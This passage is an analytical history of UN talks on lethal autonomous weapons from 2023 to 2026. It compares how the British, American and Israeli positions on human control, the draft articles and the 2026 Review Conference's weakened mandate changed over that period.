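By then Britain also had a national standard, a defence AI policy that ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Minor assessed this standard in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee for the campaign group Article 36 in April 2023. Minor considered it similar to meaningful human control but too vague, and wanted the government to say, for instance, whether it would accept weapons that identify people by their biometrics. Minor also pointed out that existing law gives no guidance on how long an individual attack may last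 or how large an area it may cover, which bears directly on Britain's claim that there was no gap in the law.

Israel's reply was the thinnest of the three. It maintained that clarifying existing law would suffice and opposed "human control" as the standard.

### From good practices to draft articles

Russia invaded Ukraine shortly before the group's first session of 2022, and the Russian delegation disputed the arrangements for so long that the chair made the meeting informal. States still submitted ten written proposals that year. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as the sponsors of one on principles and good practices. Israel was not among them. The United Kingdom also submitted its own paper on how IHL applies.

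Boulanin groups both papers with a Russian one, because all three assumed that existing law was sufficient and proposed voluntary measures. But the United States, unlike Russia, was willing to discuss a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and said that this could be compatible with the joint paper. Later in 2022, Britain and the United States endorsed a joint statement at the UN General Assembly which, according to Minor, recognised serious concerns about autonomous weapons and presented a mix of prohibitions and regulations as a way forward. In Geneva, the group agreed only to "intensify" its consideration of the proposals.

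In March 2023 the same six governments, again without Israel, submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*. The text looks much like a treaty and includes a working definition, which covers weapons that an operator can activate and then leave to identify, choose and attack targets with lethal force. Britain had objected in 2016 that nobody could define such weapons, but it accepted this definition for the purposes of these articles only.

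The table compares the draft with the ICRC's recommendations.

| Subject | Recommendations of May 2021 | Draft articles of March 2023 | Would the 2021 recommendation go beyond existing law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibit them if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects | Develop only weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control as distinction and proportionality require | Partly, because users would also have to be able to explain the effects |
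| Weapons that target people | Prohibit them | Do not design weapons to target civilians | Yes, because combatants are lawful targets |
| Types of target | Set limits, for example only objects that are military by nature | Consider limits during development | Yes, because an object can also become a lawful target through its location, purpose or use |
| Duration, area and scale | Set limits that allow human judgment about a specific attack | Consider limits during development, and adjust time or place where feasible | Yes, if states turned a case-by-case judgment into a fixed limit |
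| Civilians nearby | Restrict situations of use, for example to places without civilians | Do not attack if the commander has assessed that civilian harm will be excessive | Yes, because the law tolerates some expected harm |
| Supervision | Require effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Consider monitoring, and provide understandable controls | Largely, because no general rule requires supervision until impact |

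The prohibitions in the draft articles mostly restate IHL. Article 1 is meant to prevent weapons that forces could never use lawfully. It forbids designing a weapon for attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, so a weapon that would do so in nine attacks out of ten could pass that clause. Article 4 would still forbid individual attacks, but only when a commander "has assessed" that the harm will be excessive. The proportionality rule in the draft's annex has no such condition. Read alone, Article 4 would not cover a commander who failed to make the assessment, although Article 2 requires due diligence.

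Both the ICRC's 2021 recommendations and the draft articles would let an army use the radar-hunting munition described earlier, though the recommendations would set tighter limits on time and place. If the army reprogrammed it to hunt enemy soldiers, the ICRC's second prohibition would rule it out. The draft articles would still allow it if it distinguished soldiers from civilians reliably enough and the attack met the other rules. Under Article 5 of the draft, commanders may also need to *consider* using an autonomous weapon when that could be a feasible precaution, for instance because it would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

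The draft mainly adds practical detail. Under it, states should provide clear controls, train operators, write rules of engagement and investigate possible violations. Developers should consider ways to reduce unintended bias in the software and operators' excessive trust in automation. In 2021 the United States had thought it premature to include bias in the group's recommendations, so the talks had changed the US position on this point.

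The articles would not bind anyone. Article 7 provides that they "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". Where the text says "must", an attacker is bound only if existing law already imposes the duty. A state could therefore endorse every article without giving up any weapon it now considers lawful. A common text could still have helped military lawyers in different countries apply the law in similar ways, as Britain argued. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the report the group adopted in May 2023 affirmed that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, which both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept.

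### The Political Declaration and "not the right time"

The US also worked outside the CCW. At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, US under secretary of state Bonnie Jenkins presented a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence and autonomy. It drew on Pentagon policies and covered all military AI, not just weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'*, the declaration's measures include human control over nuclear weapons, oversight by senior officials, clearly defined missions, and testing from initial research to later updates.

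The declaration's wider scope is an advantage. A treaty on autonomous weapons may not apply when an officer orders a strike on a hospital that software has mistaken for a military base, because a person made the decision. But this is a reason to have rules on other military AI in addition to a treaty, and American officials themselves described the declaration as a complement to the Geneva talks. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, called its principles commendable but warned that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then violate them with impunity.

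When the United States launched the declaration's implementation that November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 other endorsing states, including Britain. Israel had not endorsed the declaration or joined either of the two joint papers in Geneva. All three governments opposed a treaty, but only the United States and Britain were promoting a common alternative.

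A week after the Hague conference, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. The U.S. State Department replied that it was "not the right time" (*State Department response to Breaking Defense*, 2023). It argued that negotiations would probably fail while states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. The department wanted the expert group to first clarify what IHL requires. It argued that any responsible treaty would need this work anyway, so even treaty supporters should back the joint proposal as an intermediate step.

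This position was softer than in 2020, when the delegation said it was not persuaded that a treaty was necessary. The disagreements were also real, as the long argument over definitions shows. But the department did not say how much agreement would be enough to begin negotiating, or commit the United States to negotiating once the group had reached it. It was asking treaty supporters to accept a non-binding text first, in a forum where any one government could then block treaty negotiations.

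## Draft elements, changing votes and the Review Conference, late 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the expert group a three-year mandate. The group had to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. The mandate also allowed for "other possible measures".

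This wording gave treaty supporters the word "instrument", which had worried the American delegation in 2021 because it suggested something binding. Opponents kept the consensus rule, and the clause about the instrument's nature meant the elements might end up in a protocol, a declaration or a manual. The group would also write only the elements, so the parties would still have to decide separately whether to negotiate.

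### Three submissions in 2024

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on LAWS. In their 2024 replies, the US, UK and Israel agreed that the CCW is the right forum and that existing law applies in full, but differed on what the law requires of people.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is existing law enough? | It already supplies the framework. States should clarify it, then look for gaps | Yes, there is "no gap" | Yes, for any future use in armed conflict |
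| What role must people have? | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", which is different from control | "Context-appropriate human involvement" that results in "meaningful human control" | The law contains no requirement of human control as such |
| What should the expert group do? | Clarify the law, using the 2023 draft articles | State the law and best practice, and set norms and technical standards | Discuss how existing law applies and seek outcomes by consensus |

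The United States repeated that the time was not right for treaty negotiations and that the group should first clarify existing law. It now added that, as a second step, the group should identify any gaps that need new rules. This was more open than the British and Israeli positions because it allowed that gaps might exist. But Britain had already said there was no gap, and because the group works by consensus, any government that held this view could stop the process at the second step.

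The American submission also has the clearest explanation of why Washington disliked the word "control". An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. When an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, the pilot loses control, but the system does what the pilot would want.

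The first example describes a real danger. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) cites accounts that Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza, and that operators spent about twenty seconds on each before approving a strike. Lavender recommends targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the CCW's sense. The case supports the American point that human approval can be a formality, but it does little to support the American standard of "appropriate" judgment, because a government under pressure can decide that twenty seconds is enough.

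The delegation also cited Aegis and Patriot, which it had placed outside the talks in 2016, as evidence that armed forces had for decades, and without legal controversy, used weapons that select and engage targets. They are useful evidence that autonomy is not unlawful in itself, but they mostly shoot at aircraft and missiles, so their record is of little use in judging weapons that search for people or vehicles among civilians.

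Britain went further than the United States on human involvement. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* adopts "meaningful human control", a phrase Washington had refused for years, though it says the amount of control required depends on context. It also holds that no state should develop or deploy weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. This proposed rule for all states is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law has no gap. Either existing law already forbids such weapons, in which case a treaty could say so with little disadvantage to Britain, or Britain wants other states to observe a limit that the law does not impose on them.

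Britain also called the consensus rule "crucial" and gave the usual defence of the veto, that the countries likely to develop these weapons must help to write the rules. Singapore later made a similar argument. This is a reason to include Russia, China and the United States in the talks, but it leaves open what to do if they attend for years and decline to negotiate.

Israel offered a stricter legal argument than it had in earlier years. It distinguished the primary rules of IHL, such as prohibitions on particular weapons and the rules on targeting, from concepts that may help people apply those rules. It placed control, foreseeability, predictability and reliability in the second category, and argued that a prohibition built on them would cause legal and practical problems. Israel also objected to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone, without considering where and how forces would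 use it.

Much of this is right as an account of current law, since no treaty contains a rule on human control. But supporters of a treaty were proposing to create such a rule, and its absence from current law is not a reason to reject it. Foreseeability is also harder to separate from the primary rules than Israel suggested. A commander who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot assess proportionality, and a reviewer in the same position cannot establish that its effects will stay within lawful limits.

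### The votes in New York

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and no state can veto them. Britain voted for the resolutions on LAWS in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for the first two and Israel abstained on them, but both voted against the 2025 resolution.

The change of administration in January 2025 is a likelier cause of the change in the US vote than American dislike of talks outside Geneva. Washington told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it strongly opposed parallel initiatives, but it still voted for that year's resolution. In the same month as the committee vote on LAWS, the United States and Russia opposed two other resolutions on the military use of artificial intelligence (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The vote on autonomous weapons seems to have been part of a wider refusal to let the General Assembly work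 on military AI.

### Britain and the rolling text

In Geneva, the expert group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a draft of the elements at the second session of 2024 and revised it from session to session. This "rolling text" gave governments specific wording to accept or reject, which made Britain's position harder to describe.

In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement at UN discussions in New York that called the CCW the international community's best opportunity to make progress on LAWS. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* argues that the statement was meant to keep states from taking up the issue outside Geneva. On 5 September, 42 states, including France, Germany and twelve other NATO members, declared in Geneva that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. Britain did not join them,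 although the negotiations would have stayed in the forum it had defended in May.

Two months later a member of parliament asked whether the government supported negotiations for a treaty in 2027. In *Autonomous Weapons*, the Foreign Office minister Doughty (2025) praised the CCW and restated the expert group's mandate, but did not answer yes or no. A working paper from the United Kingdom (2025) that month welcomed a "significant step change" in the discussions and called the rolling text the best opportunity to fulfil the mandate. It treated the text as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations", whereas the 42 states saw it as a basis for negotiations.

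Britain still had not joined the states supporting a treaty. It and the United States were among the eleven states that resubmitted the draft articles in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. But Britain accepted the term "meaningful human control", kept voting for the General Assembly resolutions and did not attack the text that most of its European allies wanted to negotiate. By then it disagreed with the United States mainly about substance and with France and Germany mainly about whether to begin negotiations.

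Support for starting negotiations kept growing. By 4 September 2026, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Campaigners think a request for a conference under Article 8 would need 65 parties. But the 70 had asked for negotiations by the usual route, and some might hesitate to use a procedure designed to get around Russia and the United States.

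### A report without predictability

The American delegation became less accommodating in 2026. During the March session, according to the Lieber Institute, it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This phrase emphasizes the attacker's state of mind, so an officer who relied sincerely and carefully on an unpredictable weapon might satisfy it.

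The US standard was also less settled than US statements in Geneva implied. In June 2026 the US government ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A national policy can be as strict as a treaty, but the government that wrote it can change it without other countries' agreement.

The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. On the final day, Le Poidevin of Reuters quoted diplomats who doubted that the group would agree on anything. A majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over six months and that Washington favoured something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. The United States had also formally asked at least six countries for their support. One diplomat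 took this as a sign that Washington wanted an agreement, a fair reading given that the group adopted its report by consensus that day.

The chair described the contents to the review conference's preparatory committee the following week. A machine-made transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is reliable enough for the substance of what delegates said, if not for every word. The agreed elements include:

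- A characterisation of LAWS, which the group had failed to agree on in earlier years.
- An affirmation that IHL applies, with related prohibitions and regulations.
- A requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law.
- Measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life, which rest on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.
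- Measures on responsibility and accountability.

The text kept the word "control", which the United States had refused in March, but treaty supporters gave up more than the United States did. Ireland listed what the group had dropped from the chair's draft of 5 June: recognition that LAWS need to be predictable, reliable and traceable; a role for ethical perspectives; and legal reviews of weapons after modification. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Brazil said that the group had weakened the prohibitions and failed to recognise the existing legal prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

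Delegates disagreed about whether the report preserved the two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations. France and Spain thought it did, while Cuba thought the group had removed it. Both readings are possible if, as the ICRC said, the report mostly recalls general rules of IHL, because a text can have a section on prohibitions that covers only what was already unlawful.

Suppose the software in the radar-hunting munition described earlier can add new signals to its target list during a flight, after meeting a type of radar it does not recognise. Under the rule Norway wanted, a person would have to approve the addition if it was material. Under the adopted elements, the commander must still exercise control and judgment, but two governments could disagree in good faith about whether approving the software before launch is enough. They could disagree in the same way about an update between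 flights, because the report does not explicitly require the weapon to be reviewed again.

Several of the deletions match Israel's 2024 argument that predictability and reliability are not rules of IHL. This match does not show that Israel was responsible for any of the deletions, and the diplomats who spoke to Reuters attributed the late changes to the United States and Russia.

### Four statements on what should follow

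At the preparatory committee, all four governments welcomed the report. Russia was the most direct about the next step, saying it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It called human control important for compliance with IHL but said each state should decide on its form and method.

The United States neither endorsed nor rejected negotiations. It said that the group needed more time to explain how existing rules apply and to settle when states should review modified weapons. It asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings each year, legal and technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These are sensible steps for drafting a complicated agreement, but they could equally be used to postpone one, and the delegation did not say when the preparation would be complete.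 The June draft had included reviews of modified weapons, so the United States was now citing the group's failure to agree on them as a reason for further talks.

Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report, commanded broad support and preserved the consensus. It did not mention a treaty. Israel, the last party to speak, briefly pointed out that the outcome did not prejudge the nature of the elements and said that others should view it in that light. Norway drew the opposite conclusion from the same mandate, which was for elements of an *instrument*, not elements in general. Agreement had been possible in 2023 because the mandate could be read both ways.

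Most of the other speakers wanted negotiations. The ICRC said the mandate was finished and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument. Panama proposed limiting meetings to five days a year if the parties merely renewed the old mandate, and it suggested exploring Article 8. Switzerland and Norway wanted a binding agreement but were willing to combine binding rules with political commitments or guidelines.

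### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The most detailed account of the bargaining is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favours a treaty. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. Early in the week a clear majority nonetheless backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to finish in one year. The proposal then weakened in stages:

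1. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, the sign of disagreement. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate".
3. During the night the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption.
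4. At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The last change attracted the most attention, but the third was probably more important. Once the majority had stopped presuming that the result would be a protocol, even successful negotiations could have produced a non-binding document. The word "elaborate" was also familiar, since the 2021 conference had told the group to elaborate possible measures. But the new mandate goes a step beyond those of 2021 and 2023, because the group now has to write an instrument instead of measures or elements.

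Russia made the final objections. According to Løvold, it would not accept "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text during the week, and describes the last night's concessions as attempts to win over both governments, but does not report a specific American refusal that night. Before the conference, Edwards (2026) had reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Washington was expected to oppose treaty negotiations, so it might well have refused if Russia had not. As in 2021, Russia's refusal meant that the United States did not have to show how far it would go to oppose them.

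The evidence about Israel is thinner. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, names it alongside Russia and the United States as an opponent of a binding treaty, as the head of Stop Killer Robots had at the start of the week. Løvold does not mention Israel in connection with the drafting. Israel may have opposed a treaty without having to do much to prevent one. Neither Løvold nor Mills names Britain among the opponents. This fits Britain's conciliatory tone in September but does not show that it supported a mandate to negotiate.

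The expert group will continue until 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the parties left it to the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Any government that wants a non-binding text can refuse to recommend anything else. Treaty supporters can likewise refuse to recommend a non-binding text, but if neither side gives in, there will be no instrument, only the existing law that opponents have always said is enough.
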